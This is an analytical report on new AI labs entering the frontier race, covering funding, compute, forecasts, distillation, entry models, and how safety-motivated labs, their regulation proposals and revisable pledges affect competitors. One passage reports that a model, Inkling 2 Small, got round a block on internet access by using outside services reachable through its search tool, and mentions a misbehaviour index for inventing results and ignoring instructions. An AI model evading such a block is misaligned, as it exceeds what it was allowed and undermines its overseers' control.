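| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Jeff Dean, ex-Google | $1.2 billion | none |

Some of the totals are uncertain. For Safe Superintelligence, FutureSearch adds a $5 billion investment from the chipmaker Nvidia to about $3 billion from earlier rounds. But 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a PitchBook figure of $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, which would make the total $12 billion. For Reflection, FutureSearch considers only $2.1 billion firmly confirmed, and the higher figure includes a round that data providers report.

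Safe Superintelligence is a safety-motivated lab with no revenue, and its only planned product is a safe superintelligence. Thinking Machines sells a service for customizing models, and Reflection publishes its models' weights, the numbers needed to run them. Silver wants AI to learn from its own experience instead of human data. LeCun thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence and is building models of the physical world. Discovery Loop aims to automate research, starting with machine learning.

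A famous founder can attract money and staff quickly, as happened at Discovery Loop. Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, reports that the company received thousands of job applications within a day of its launch, and that four months later it had a team of 43 and more investment offers than it accepted.

Entrants include established companies as well as new startups with famous founders. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and two years later its Grok 4 ranked among the best models. In August 2026, FutureSearch named xAI among the companies that could not keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. In China, established companies and younger labs publish strong open-weight models. According to FutureSearch, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was from Xiaomi, a company better known for its phones. By early November, the best was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot.

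### What it costs to enter

In November 2025, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* put the cost of training a frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars and forecast that it would soon approach $1 billion. Each of the six labs could therefore pay for at least one such model, and Safe Superintelligence could pay for several. But to stay at the frontier, a lab has to train another, larger model soon afterwards.

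In the numerical market, a baker pays 150 to enter regardless of how much the other bakers have spent. In frontier AI, the entry cost depends on what the leaders spend, so it can rise while a newcomer is still raising money. Radical Ventures puts the frontier labs' cumulative funding at nearly $400 billion. The six newcomers have raised about $18 billion, less than 5 per cent of that.

The gap in computing power is similar. People in the industry measure large data centres by the electricity they draw. FutureSearch's median forecasts for the end of 2028 range from 0.03 gigawatts at AMI Labs to 0.9 at Thinking Machines. The six medians total about 1.7 gigawatts, whereas OpenAI's Stargate project is heading for about 10.

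A lab can rent computing power instead of building data centres, which turns a large upfront cost into a monthly one. Reflection pays $150 million a month for capacity at Colossus 2, a campus built for xAI, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. At that rate, the $4.6 billion that Reflection may have raised would cover about 31 months of rent, and the $2.1 billion that FutureSearch considers confirmed would cover 14, if Reflection spent the money on nothing else.

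Radical Ventures argues that money is no longer the real constraint, because a lab also needs a supplier to guarantee it computing power for several years. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) has such a guarantee in a deal for at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation systems from early 2027. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that Safe Superintelligence expects its own Nvidia deal to increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

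Nvidia also led Reflection's $2 billion round and holds a stake in Ineffable. It is like the landlord who owned every suitable bakery site, except that it returns some of what it charges to selected labs as investment.

Investing in an AI lab costs Nvidia less than it costs other investors, because the lab spends some of the money on Nvidia chips. Suppose Nvidia puts $5 billion into a lab that spends 60 per cent of it on Nvidia chips, and half the price of each chip is profit. Nvidia gets $1.5 billion back, so its stake has a net cost of $3.5 billion. A chipmaker in this position will fund some labs that an ordinary investor would turn down. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, September 2026) describes talks in which Nvidia would supply about half of a $5 to $6 billion round. But when entrants depend so heavily on one company, their number could also fall quickly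 if that company stopped investing.

### When newcomers might reach the frontier

FutureSearch forecast when each of the six labs would first have a frontier model. The range in the last column runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so FutureSearch gives a one in ten chance of a date before the range starts.

| Lab | Median date | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
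| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines Lab | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

A frontier model here means one of the top five on a recognized index. If a lab releases nothing, reporting and independent experts must credibly establish that its model is in the same class. The definition is relative, so a lab could match today's leaders in 2031 and still not qualify. For labs that publish their models, the forecast also assumes displacement, because a new model can enter the top five only by pushing another out. The displaced model's developer may still continue operating.

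The ranges are wide partly because Safe Superintelligence publishes nothing, so outsiders can barely judge its progress. Ineffable and AMI Labs add uncertainty because their methods may fail, or may succeed in ways that an index for language models does not measure. "Never" also includes good outcomes for the founders. FutureSearch counts a takeover by a larger company as the end of a lab's independent path to the frontier, and Radical Ventures treats such a sale as the ordinary outcome for a neolab.

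Together, the forecasts imply a more open frontier than each lab's late median date suggests. By September 2029, Reflection has a 25 per cent chance of having a frontier model, and each of the other labs except AMI Labs has at least a 10 per cent chance. If these chances were independent, the probability that at least one lab succeeds by then would be over 50 per cent. But they are correlated, because all six labs would benefit if the leaders stalled. With the strongest correlation these odds allow, the probability could be as low as 25 per cent.

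Even so, newcomers may arrive too late to matter. Safe Superintelligence's median date is almost seven years after its founding. In Gan's model of three racing labs, the period from automated engineering to superhuman AI lasts 18 months. Free entry is a long-run condition, and a race that short would end before it applied. FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of the six has "anything serious".

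The same technology could speed up the newcomers. Dean reports that Discovery Loop has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which AI agents work on the company's own models and infrastructure, and that its staff are at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere. The productivity figure is a founder's estimate based on unnamed metrics. If small teams can automate most of their research, they will need fewer researchers to catch up. But computing power will then limit everyone's progress, and the leaders have far more of it.

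### Breaking even without profits

In the bread market, the last firm to enter takes in exactly what it spends. Safe Superintelligence has no revenue and no plans to sell anything soon, so we cannot use its accounts to check whether it breaks even in the theory's sense. The condition depends on what is expected when a firm decides to enter. A lab that loses money for ten years satisfies it if investors think the eventual payoff, multiplied by the chance of getting it, just covers what they put in.

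By a rough calculation, investors who backed 40 labs would break even if one became worth $200 billion and the rest became worthless. This assumes that each lab raises $1 billion in return for a fifth of the company, about the share that Ineffable's valuation of $5.1 billion implies. Investors would put in $40 billion in total, and their fifth of the winner would be worth the same amount. Radical Ventures puts the valuations of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the hundreds of billions, so one success on that scale would be enough. The calculation leaves out the years of waiting and the dilution of the first investors' share by later ones.

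FutureSearch argues that people who fund neolabs are betting against superintelligence, because if AI is about to improve itself rapidly, the leaders will win and a lab that arrives in the 2030s will be worthless. This is plausible for an investor who wants to own the next frontier lab, but it does not follow for one who expects to sell the lab to a larger company in two years, or for a chipmaker that profits from the lab's spending.

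Investors may also misjudge how much AI labs will earn. In the model, firms forecast their profits correctly, so entry stops when one more firm would lose money. If investors overestimate profits, too many labs enter and the average lab loses money. Entry falls once investors notice.

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Lower share prices reduce what a new lab can expect from a stock market listing or a sale, which should deter some founders and investors. In the contest from the section on research races, with a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 4, five labs entered and spent a total of 80 on effort. If the prize falls to 64, only four enter and they spend a total of 48.

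But entry costs can fall too. Early in December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* summarized a report by The Information that server sellers were offloading stock and chip rental rates were falling. The head of one AI startup called this a "welcome correction" for neolabs. Suppose the price of everything a lab buys falls by 36 per cent, as the prize did. The entry cost is then 2.56, and five labs enter again. They spend about 51 on effort, but at the lower prices this buys as much computing power as 80 did before. A fall in AI shares therefore slows the race only if the expected prize falls by more than the cost of competing for it.

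So far, investors have kept funding new labs. On 6 November, Business Insider reported that Thinking Machines was in talks to raise $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, more than three times its value in July 2025. Discovery Loop announced its $1.2 billion round on 2 December. Both labs probably began negotiating before the worst of the fall, so these rounds are weak evidence about 2027. Discovery Loop's round was oversubscribed, which suggests that it was not the marginal entrant and that investors would have funded a somewhat less promising lab.

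### Leading and following

The free-entry models work best when the next firm to enter is much like the last. In October 2026, the top five models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of general ability, scored between 54 and 58. The best open-weight model scored 46, Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 30, and the first Inkling scored about 25. A few developers have similarly strong models at the top, and many more can produce a respectable but clearly weaker one.

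Following the frontier has become quick and fairly cheap. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the model scored 31 on the November index, which uses a different scale. On the same index, the lab's previous small model scored 13 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.

The last large stage of training used 2,048 chips for nine days, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026). That is about 440,000 chip-hours, which would cost $2.2 million at an assumed rent of $5 an hour. Salaries, failed experiments and earlier training stages would add much more, but thousands of companies could afford this stage.

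Part of the saving comes from distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A lab gives the stronger model many problems, discards the wrong answers, and trains its own model to reproduce the rest, including the reasoning. The new model learns from worked solutions that the stronger model's developer may have needed a lot of trial and error to obtain. According to 智东西, Thinking Machines trained Inkling 2 Small partly on reasoning and task records from Moonshot's Kimi K3, after filtering them for correctness and alignment.

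Distillation can produce a model that beats its teacher on some tests. In the lab's own comparison on six coding and research tests, Inkling 2 Small beat Kimi K3 on three and lost on three. Its training also included hundreds of thousands of automatically graded coding tasks, so it did not depend on Kimi K3's solutions alone. By then, however, Moonshot had a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did better than both on a test of writing efficient code for AI chips.

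A lab at the frontier has no stronger model to distill, so it has to pay for the failed experiments itself. The gap between frontier models and those behind them is clearest on tasks with no maximum score. When Thinking Machines asked models to speed up a piece of chip code, Inkling 2 Small made it 6 times as fast and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made it almost 19 times as fast.

Like the public bakery that published its recipes, a lab that sells access to a strong model makes entry cheaper, whether it wants to or not. Rivals can learn enough from the model to catch up, but not to take the lead. This copying also makes leading less profitable. Radical Ventures lists distillation and open weights among the main risks to neolabs, because rivals can copy a capability before its developer has earned much from it. A leader can protect itself by keeping its best model private, which makes the frontier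 harder to enter and for outsiders to see.

A developer well behind the frontier can still have trouble controlling its models. On Thinking Machines' own index of misbehaviour, such as inventing results or ignoring instructions, Inkling 2 Small scored 14.9, compared with 75.2 for its predecessor and 0.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. During one training run, a monitor caught the model getting round a block on internet access by using outside services reachable through its search tool. The lab stopped the run and strengthened its safeguards before continuing.

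### How well the model fits

The free-entry model fits the followers reasonably well. Many firms can enter, their models are close substitutes, and distillation keeps their costs similar. If one expanded, some of the others would probably leave the market or sell themselves to larger companies, and if one closed, customers would soon have another model of similar quality. The fit is inexact because a state or a large parent company can keep a follower going at a loss, and a follower that gives its weights away may not be trying to cover its costs from sales.

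Frontier AI is closer to the town where only four bakers know how to bake, in that few developers know how to build it. A new frontier lab takes sales and prospects from its rivals but is unlikely to drive one out, since the rivals' owners can afford years of losses and hope for an enormous prize. The displacement formula therefore overstates how many rivals such a lab drives out.

For the same reason, newcomers are slow to replace a frontier lab that holds back. In Gan's three-lab race, one lab's restraint achieved 27 per cent of what a common rule would, or nothing if a newcomer was certain to take its place. If the race lasts from December 2026 to the middle of 2028, FutureSearch gives three of the six labs roughly a one in ten chance each of reaching the frontier in time. The chance that at least one of them does is about 27 per cent, if their chances are independent. The restraint would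 then still achieve about 20 per cent of what a common rule would. The true figure should be higher, because some of these labs would reach the frontier whether or not anyone slowed down.

Established followers could fill the gap sooner than any startup. In October, Xiaomi's best model was 8 points short of fifth place on the index, while Beam 1.0 was 24 points short. Companies such as Xiaomi, Moonshot and xAI already have working models and customers, so moving up would cost them less than starting would cost a new lab. In a longer race, they are the most likely marginal entrants, and the number of them that could afford to move up matters more than the number of neolabs.

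## Whether a safety-motivated lab deters or invites new labs

A company such as Xiaomi or Moonshot considers who is already at the frontier when deciding whether to move up to it. A safety-motivated lab there may deter the company, or may encourage it by showing that a newcomer can succeed. Founders of such labs usually argue that powerful AI is coming whatever they do.

### "It will happen anyway"

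In May 2015, about half a year before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he added, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails released mainly through the lawsuit between the two men.

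Dario Amodei and six other researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The blogger Philipp Dubach writes that they started from the belief that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded labs are at the frontier. Askell and colleagues' defence of Anthropic also depends on powerful AI "coming regardless". Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers.

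These statements name different rivals, but each combines two claims. One is that the same amount of AI development would happen without this lab. The other is that it matters who does it.

Taken literally, the first claim is that a safety-motivated lab has no long-run effect on the number of labs or their total effort. In the contest with a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 4, five labs enter and together spend 80 on effort. If one of the five is a safety-motivated lab, it has replaced another lab and total effort is still 80. The only difference is that a more careful lab does a fifth of the work.

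The weaker claim that somebody will eventually build powerful AI is easier to believe, but it does not justify founding a lab, because an extra lab could still make AI arrive sooner and more dangerously. In Gan's model, AI arrives even without a fourth lab, but adding one brings it three months sooner and makes a catastrophe more likely.

The argument can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two groups of researchers would each prefer that nobody raced, but each expects the other to start. Both found labs, and each can then point to the other as proof it was right. Altman's email mentioned only Google. By November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) referred to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" and argued that in such a world it matters enormously how they build it. That argument is good if the number of actors is taken as given, but OpenAI and Anthropic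 are two of them, and former OpenAI employees founded several others.

Some critics reject the premise. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technologies develop where there is money to be made and regulation changes what is profitable. Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, complains that Anthropic's founding rationale leaves out how the company's actions will affect other labs.

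Other critics argue that safety-minded researchers have sped up AI, and Anthropic's *Core views* contains some evidence for this. It says that in 2019 members of the future founding team worked out scaling laws, which predict how much better a model gets with more data and computing power. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Others might have done both within a year or two, but this reply repeats the "anyway" argument.

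Nobody can observe which labs would have existed without OpenAI and Anthropic, but we can examine each way a lab might keep others out or bring them in.

### Taking customers, capital, chips and staff

A frontier lab wins customers whom a newcomer would need. The analyst Benedict Evans (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by the middle of 2026. Most of that $38 billion increase was new spending. Little of it can have come from other labs' existing sales, since OpenAI's revenue had apparently only recently passed $30 billion. Another lab might have won the new spending if Anthropic had not existed. The theory predicts this kind of displacement, which does not appear in any company's accounts.

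Capital looks scarcer, but investors have kept funding new labs. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in 2026, while the 40 or so neolabs that Radical Ventures counts have raised about $40 billion in total. A round of that size would leave much less for newcomers if investors had a fixed sum to put into AI. Some investors back both established labs and new ones. Google, for example, develops its own frontier models and also invests in Mirendil, a startup whose founders came from Anthropic.

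Unlike competition for customers, competition for chips could deter entry. If a large lab drives up the price of computing power, the marginal entrant's costs rise, so neutrality fails and total activity falls. The evidence for this is weak, since well-funded newcomers have obtained large supplies and chip rents were falling at the end of 2026. Some of what the big labs spend on chips also reaches newcomers as investment from Nvidia.

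A safety-motivated lab's effect on its rivals' staffing depends on where its researchers would otherwise have worked. When seven researchers left OpenAI to found Anthropic, OpenAI lost some of the people who had built its best model, yet it released ChatGPT the following year. A safety-motivated lab may also attract people who would not have worked at an ordinary AI company, which adds to the supply of frontier researchers instead of taking them from rivals. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) links to an article in which Yoshua Bengio, who advised OpenAI at its founding, urges people who prioritize safety to leave frontier companies. That advice makes most sense if their work there speeds up the race. If ordinary researchers would take their places, leaving would make the labs less careful without slowing them down.

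### Staff who leave to found labs

The clearest evidence that safety-motivated labs invite entry is the list of companies their people have founded, including four from OpenAI. Musk, one of OpenAI's first two chairs, founded xAI in 2023. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) quotes a later post in which OpenAI's founders complained that he had told them they would fail and then "started a competitor". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, later founded Safe Superintelligence, Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines, and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

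A lab with a mission may be especially likely to produce new competitors. Researchers who lose a dispute about how to develop AI safely have a reason to leave and start a lab that does it their way, and they can justify the new lab with the same argument that justified the old one.

Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025 and started their own lab, Mirendil. Six months later it announced a first round of $200 million at a $1 billion valuation (Dina 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*), and in November 2026 it raised another $1 billion (Rojas 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). It launched with 20 researchers and engineers from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

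It is less clear that Mirendil exists because of Anthropic. Its two leading founders met at Google in 2019 and spent only about a year at Anthropic, so they might have started a company from Google instead. But Mehta built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for AI research, and Mirendil's product is a platform designed to do the work of an entire AI lab.

Ordinary companies produce new labs too. The best-known founder came from OpenAI at two of the six largest neolabs in the previous section, and from Google, DeepMind or Meta at the other four. To show that safety-motivated labs produce new labs at a higher rate, we would need to compare how many founders each company has produced per hundred researchers.

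In theory, whether a spin-off adds a competitor depends on what limits entry. If anyone can open a bakery, an apprentice who leaves to open one takes the place of another newcomer, so the number of bakeries stays the same. But if only four people know how to bake, an apprentice who learns from one of them and leaves to open a bakery becomes a fifth competitor.

The same conditions determine whether the original lab displaced anyone. If many developers are waiting to enter, a safety-motivated lab keeps one of them out and its spin-offs do little harm. If few people can build a frontier model, the "anyway" argument fails for both the lab and its spin-offs, because the lab adds a competitor when it opens and may add more when its staff leave. Few developers can currently reach the frontier, so spin-offs that reach it probably add to the number of competitors there, while those that stay behind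 it mostly replace other followers.

We can extend the earlier condition for a safer lab to include its spin-offs. Suppose a lab does harm *h*₀, a typical rival does *h*, and the lab leads to *s* more labs that are as harmful as a typical rival. It lowers total harm if and only if the number of rivals displaced, *d*, satisfies

*h*₀ + *s* × *h* < *d* × *h*.

A spin-off with a 10 per cent chance of reaching the frontier counts as 0.1 of a rival. If a lab does half as much harm as a typical rival and has one such spin-off, it has to displace at least 0.6 of a rival instead of 0.5.

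The requirement becomes much stricter when the spin-offs succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI and Anthropic each do half as much harm as a typical rival and xAI does as much as a typical rival. Together they do as much harm as two typical rivals, so founding OpenAI lowered total harm only if these three labs have kept out more than two typical rivals. This assumes that the founders of Anthropic and xAI would not have started labs without OpenAI. If they would have, OpenAI is responsible only for the harm it does itself, which is half that of a typical rival.

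### Proof that a newcomer can succeed

About five years after Anthropic's founding, investors valued it at $965 billion in the round that raised $65 billion. The next founders can show this figure to investors. If investors again pay $1 billion for a fifth of each lab, as in the previous section's rough calculation, one success on Anthropic's scale would cover their stakes in 193 labs, so about a half per cent chance of such a success would be enough to justify backing a lab.

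In the simple contest, the number of labs is the square root of the prize divided by the entry cost. A prize of 100 and an entry cost of 4 give five labs. If a safety-motivated lab is one of the five, it displaces one other lab and has four rivals. Suppose its success then convinces others that the prize is really 144. Six labs enter, so it has five rivals, which cancels the displacement. Each lab also spends more to win the larger prize, and total effort rises from 80 to 120. A lab could therefore leave the number of its competitors unchanged and still make the race 50% faster.

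The lab is responsible only for what people learn from its own success. ChatGPT had already shown in 2022 that a young company could get ahead of Google, and xAI's rapid rise showed it again. Each further success probably persuades fewer people than the one before, so this effect was likely largest for OpenAI and smaller for Anthropic, and would likely be smaller still for Safe Superintelligence.

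A lab's success can also reveal how expensive the race is. OpenAI recalls that its founders first planned to raise $100 million, and that Musk wanted to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless". The non-profit raised only about $135 million in donations, and the founders realized they would need far more than they had imagined. Musk wrote that the project needed billions of dollars a year or they should forget it. A would-be entrant who learns from this history may stay out. But investors continue to fund new labs, which suggests that most of them have paid more attention to the valuations.

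### Publishing methods and selling access

A lab that publishes its methods lowers the cost of entry for other labs. At its founding, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code and would share any patents with the world. Anthropic generally does not publish work that makes models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress.

Suppose published methods cut the entry cost in the contest from 4 to 1. The number of labs doubles to ten, but total effort rises only from 80 to 90, because each lab spends 9 on effort instead of 16. If the lab also publishes safety methods that every other lab adopts, total harm falls as long as those methods cut the harm per unit of effort by more than about 11 per cent.

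Some methods, however, improve both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, makes models better behaved and also much more useful. In its *Core views*, Anthropic acknowledges a debate about whether this was safety research and maintains that it was. A new lab that adopts the method gets a better product as well as a safer model, which makes entry more attractive. Scaling laws may have had a larger effect on entry, because they gave investors confidence that more computing power would produce a better model.

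Labs also help newcomers by selling access to their models. According to Rojas, Mirendil's platform runs Anthropic's and OpenAI's models alongside open ones and its own. Mirendil reported in October that one researcher working with AI agents had trained a language model from scratch in three and a half months, with less than $10 million of computing, and that agents wrote over 99 per cent of the code. This shows that a very small team can now build a language model, but not that it can build a frontier model, for which the computing alone costs far more.

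According to Dina, the big labs' terms of service forbid outsiders from using their models to build better AI, as the labs do internally. These terms are hard to enforce, and one lab gains little by enforcing them alone. A newcomer refused by Anthropic could turn to OpenAI, Google or an open-weight model that is some months behind. Access to one lab's models is decisive only if those models can do something that no others can.

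### The room that restraint leaves

In the models with free entry, a lab that holds back only makes room for others. Claude's early history fits this pattern. Anthropic trained the first version in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and by March 2023 Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude because it was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use.

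If releasing Claude would have started the same boom, Anthropic's restraint delayed it by about eight months at most. The delay may have been worthwhile, but it lasted only until a competitor acted. Holding back also gave OpenAI the advantage of being first, although the two companies may have been close enough that OpenAI would have responded within weeks if Anthropic had released Claude.

In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. According to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed within hours. If the leaders slowed down together, none of them would take another's place. The companies just behind them could still catch up, probably quickly at first and more slowly once they had no stronger models to learn from. A joint slowdown could therefore gain some time even if it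 didn't bind the followers.

A lasting slowdown would have to bind newcomers as well, so it needs rules that restrict entry or at least what an entrant may do. Trent writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's proposal "functions like a moat", and he is right that pacing comes with entry barriers, whatever the motive.

### Rules that raise the cost of entry

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that governments regulate frontier AI somewhat as they regulate aircraft. Developers whose models exceed a threshold of computing power would have to let a qualified third party test those models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also wanted tighter export controls on chips and the machines that make them.

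Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, responds in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that such rules would protect Anthropic from competition. He argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing, that a start-up with ten employees could not handle the paperwork, and that restrictions on open models would force customers to buy from companies such as Anthropic. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes rules for its own benefit.

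Anthropic's reply is that small developers would be exempt. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside Amodei's essay, covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Penalties would rise with a company's revenue. A year earlier, Anthropic proposed transparency rules with a suggested revenue cutoff of about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it praised the law's exemptions for startups and smaller companies.

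The exemption answers the complaint about the ten-person start-up. Mirendil would also be exempt unless, in a single year, it spent most of the $1.2 billion it has raised. The exemption protects companies behind the frontier, but a newcomer trying to reach the frontier could lose it before having any revenue. Reflection's computing lease alone costs $1.8 billion a year, so if most of that computing went to research, the company would be covered once it trained a large enough model.

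The extra cost need not be large for a company of that size. If testing and reporting cost $50 million a year, that would be 5 per cent of the $1 billion a company must spend before it is covered on that ground, and few investors willing to pay the rest would withdraw over it. The power to block a model is a greater deterrent, because an investor could lose everything the model cost to train.

The exemption has two other weaknesses. First, a small developer cannot count on staying exempt. A regulator would review the criteria every year, and Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may eventually be needed because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. Second, an exempt developer might still depend on models from covered companies. Thinking Machines trained Inkling 2 Small partly on records from Moonshot's Kimi K3. If the rules kept the best open-weight models off the market,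 smaller developers' costs would rise even though they were exempt.

A rule can increase established labs' profits and reduce danger at the same time. Suppose a testing requirement raises the entry cost in the contest from 4 to 5 for all five labs. Each would then lose 1, so one leaves. The remaining four spend 18.75 each. Total effort falls from 80 to 75, which slows the race, and each lab earns a profit of 1.25, which gives it a reason to support the rule. To show that a rule is bad, a critic would therefore have to show that a different rule could achieve as much safety while shutting out fewer competitors, not just that Anthropic or OpenAI would gain from it.

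### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language and said it did not contain everything the company would like to see in law.

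This time the loudest critics thought the bill's rules were too weak. Outside evaluators would assess frontier companies, but Hashim reports that the evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or official standards. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI.

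This bill would be a poor way for Anthropic to shut out competitors, as it has been accused of wanting to do. Hashim quotes a lawyer who expects auditors to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price, and cheap audits would hardly keep anyone out. The bill would protect established labs more from regulators than from rivals, because it would stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. A newcomer that reached the frontier would get the same protection.

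Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic intends to revise the bill after the criticism, and that Cimino conceded the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Amodei's November essay then set out principles for stronger legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) lists five in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

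A speed limit would affect entry differently from a testing fee. It would bind the leaders first and let followers catch up, but it would also stop a newcomer from racing ahead. This would shrink the prize for entering, which is also how a fall in AI shares slowed the contest in the previous section. Mirendil is small enough to escape the thresholds in the June framework, yet its business is selling AI that improves AI. A speed limit with the same exemption could move some research on such AI from large labs to small ones instead of slowing it down.

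### Pledges that a lab can revise

A lab might try to influence entry by announcing in advance how it will behave. In its *Core views* of 2023, Anthropic said it planned to commit to developing models beyond certain capability levels only if it could meet safety standards. These commitments became its Responsible Scaling Policy. In late February 2026, it changed a central part of that policy. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* (2026), the company had promised to delay models that could pose catastrophic risks, but will now delay them only if it believes it has a significant lead.

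The new condition makes some sense under free entry. Under the old pledge, rivals could expect that Anthropic might stop and leave its place to them, whereas now it would stop only if it had a significant lead. But the condition may seldom be met. The top models in October 2026 were so close together that any company would have struggled to show such a lead. The pledge therefore offers little protection in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

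OpenAI has also planned limits on itself. In November 2015, according to emails published by OpenAI, Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. How strict such a rule is depends on the board that applies it. OpenAI's launch announcement included the hope that AI would be spread as widely "as is possible safely", in the copy reproduced the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). The version on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

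Amodei defends flexibility in a footnote to his June essay. He writes that a fixed list of safety requirements is likely to waste most of a company's effort on things that turn out not to matter, and that voluntary frameworks are much easier to change than laws. This is a good reason to let a lab revise the details of its tests, but a weaker reason to let it revise the conditions under which it will stop. *The Enlightened Absolutists* makes a related criticism of Claude's constitution, which Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces, and could rewrite at any time.

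A safety-motivated lab faces the same problem as the government that sells part of its public firm after rivals have entered. Potential entrants respond to what they expect the lab to do later, not to what it announces now. If they believed its pledges, a pledge to stay ahead no matter what might deter them, and a pledge to hold back might invite them. If the lab can rewrite either pledge whenever it becomes burdensome, neither should have much effect on entry.

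For a lab that really intends to hold back, not being believed is not entirely bad. In Gan's model, most of the benefit of one lab's restraint came from that lab itself rather than from its rivals' response. A newcomer that was sure of the restraint could cancel this benefit by entering the race. A lab that kept a promise nobody believed would therefore do more good than one whose credible promise attracted a newcomer. It would lose the chance to persuade its existing rivals to slow down too, but that was worth much less.

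### Observations that would settle the matter

The next table lists the channels, whether each one deters or invites entry, the strength of the evidence and what would settle the question. The evidence that labs invite entry is better than the evidence that they deter it, partly because it is harder to observe companies that never opened.

| Channel | Effect on entry | Evidence | What would settle it |
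|---|---|---|---|
| Taking customers | Deters | Weak. Most revenue growth was new spending | Whether would-be founders drop plans after a leading lab enters their market |
| Taking capital | Deters | Weak. New labs still raise billions | Whether investors who join a large round then fund fewer new labs than similar investors who could not get in |
| Taking chips and staff | Deters | Very weak. Well-funded newcomers get both | Entrants that had money but gave up because they could not obtain chips or hire |
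| Staff who found labs | Invites, mainly where founders are scarce | Strong that it happens, weak that it would not have happened otherwise | Founders per hundred researchers at safety-motivated labs and at other AI companies |
| Proof of success | Invites | Moderate. Large valuations came before much of the new funding | Funding offers to new labs just before and just after a newcomer's unexpected success |
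| Published methods and model access | Invites | Moderate for followers, weak for the frontier | Whether newcomers' costs rise when a leading lab stops publishing or withdraws a model |
| Restraint | Invites | Weak. One episode in 2022 fits | Whether followers raise their spending after the leaders slow down |
| Safety rules | Deters near the frontier | Weak. The strictest proposals are not yet law | Whether developers cluster just below the thresholds for revenue and research spending |
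| Revisable pledges | Little effect either way | Moderate that labs revise them, very weak on how others respond | Whether rivals' internal plans changed after Anthropic's revision of February 2026 |
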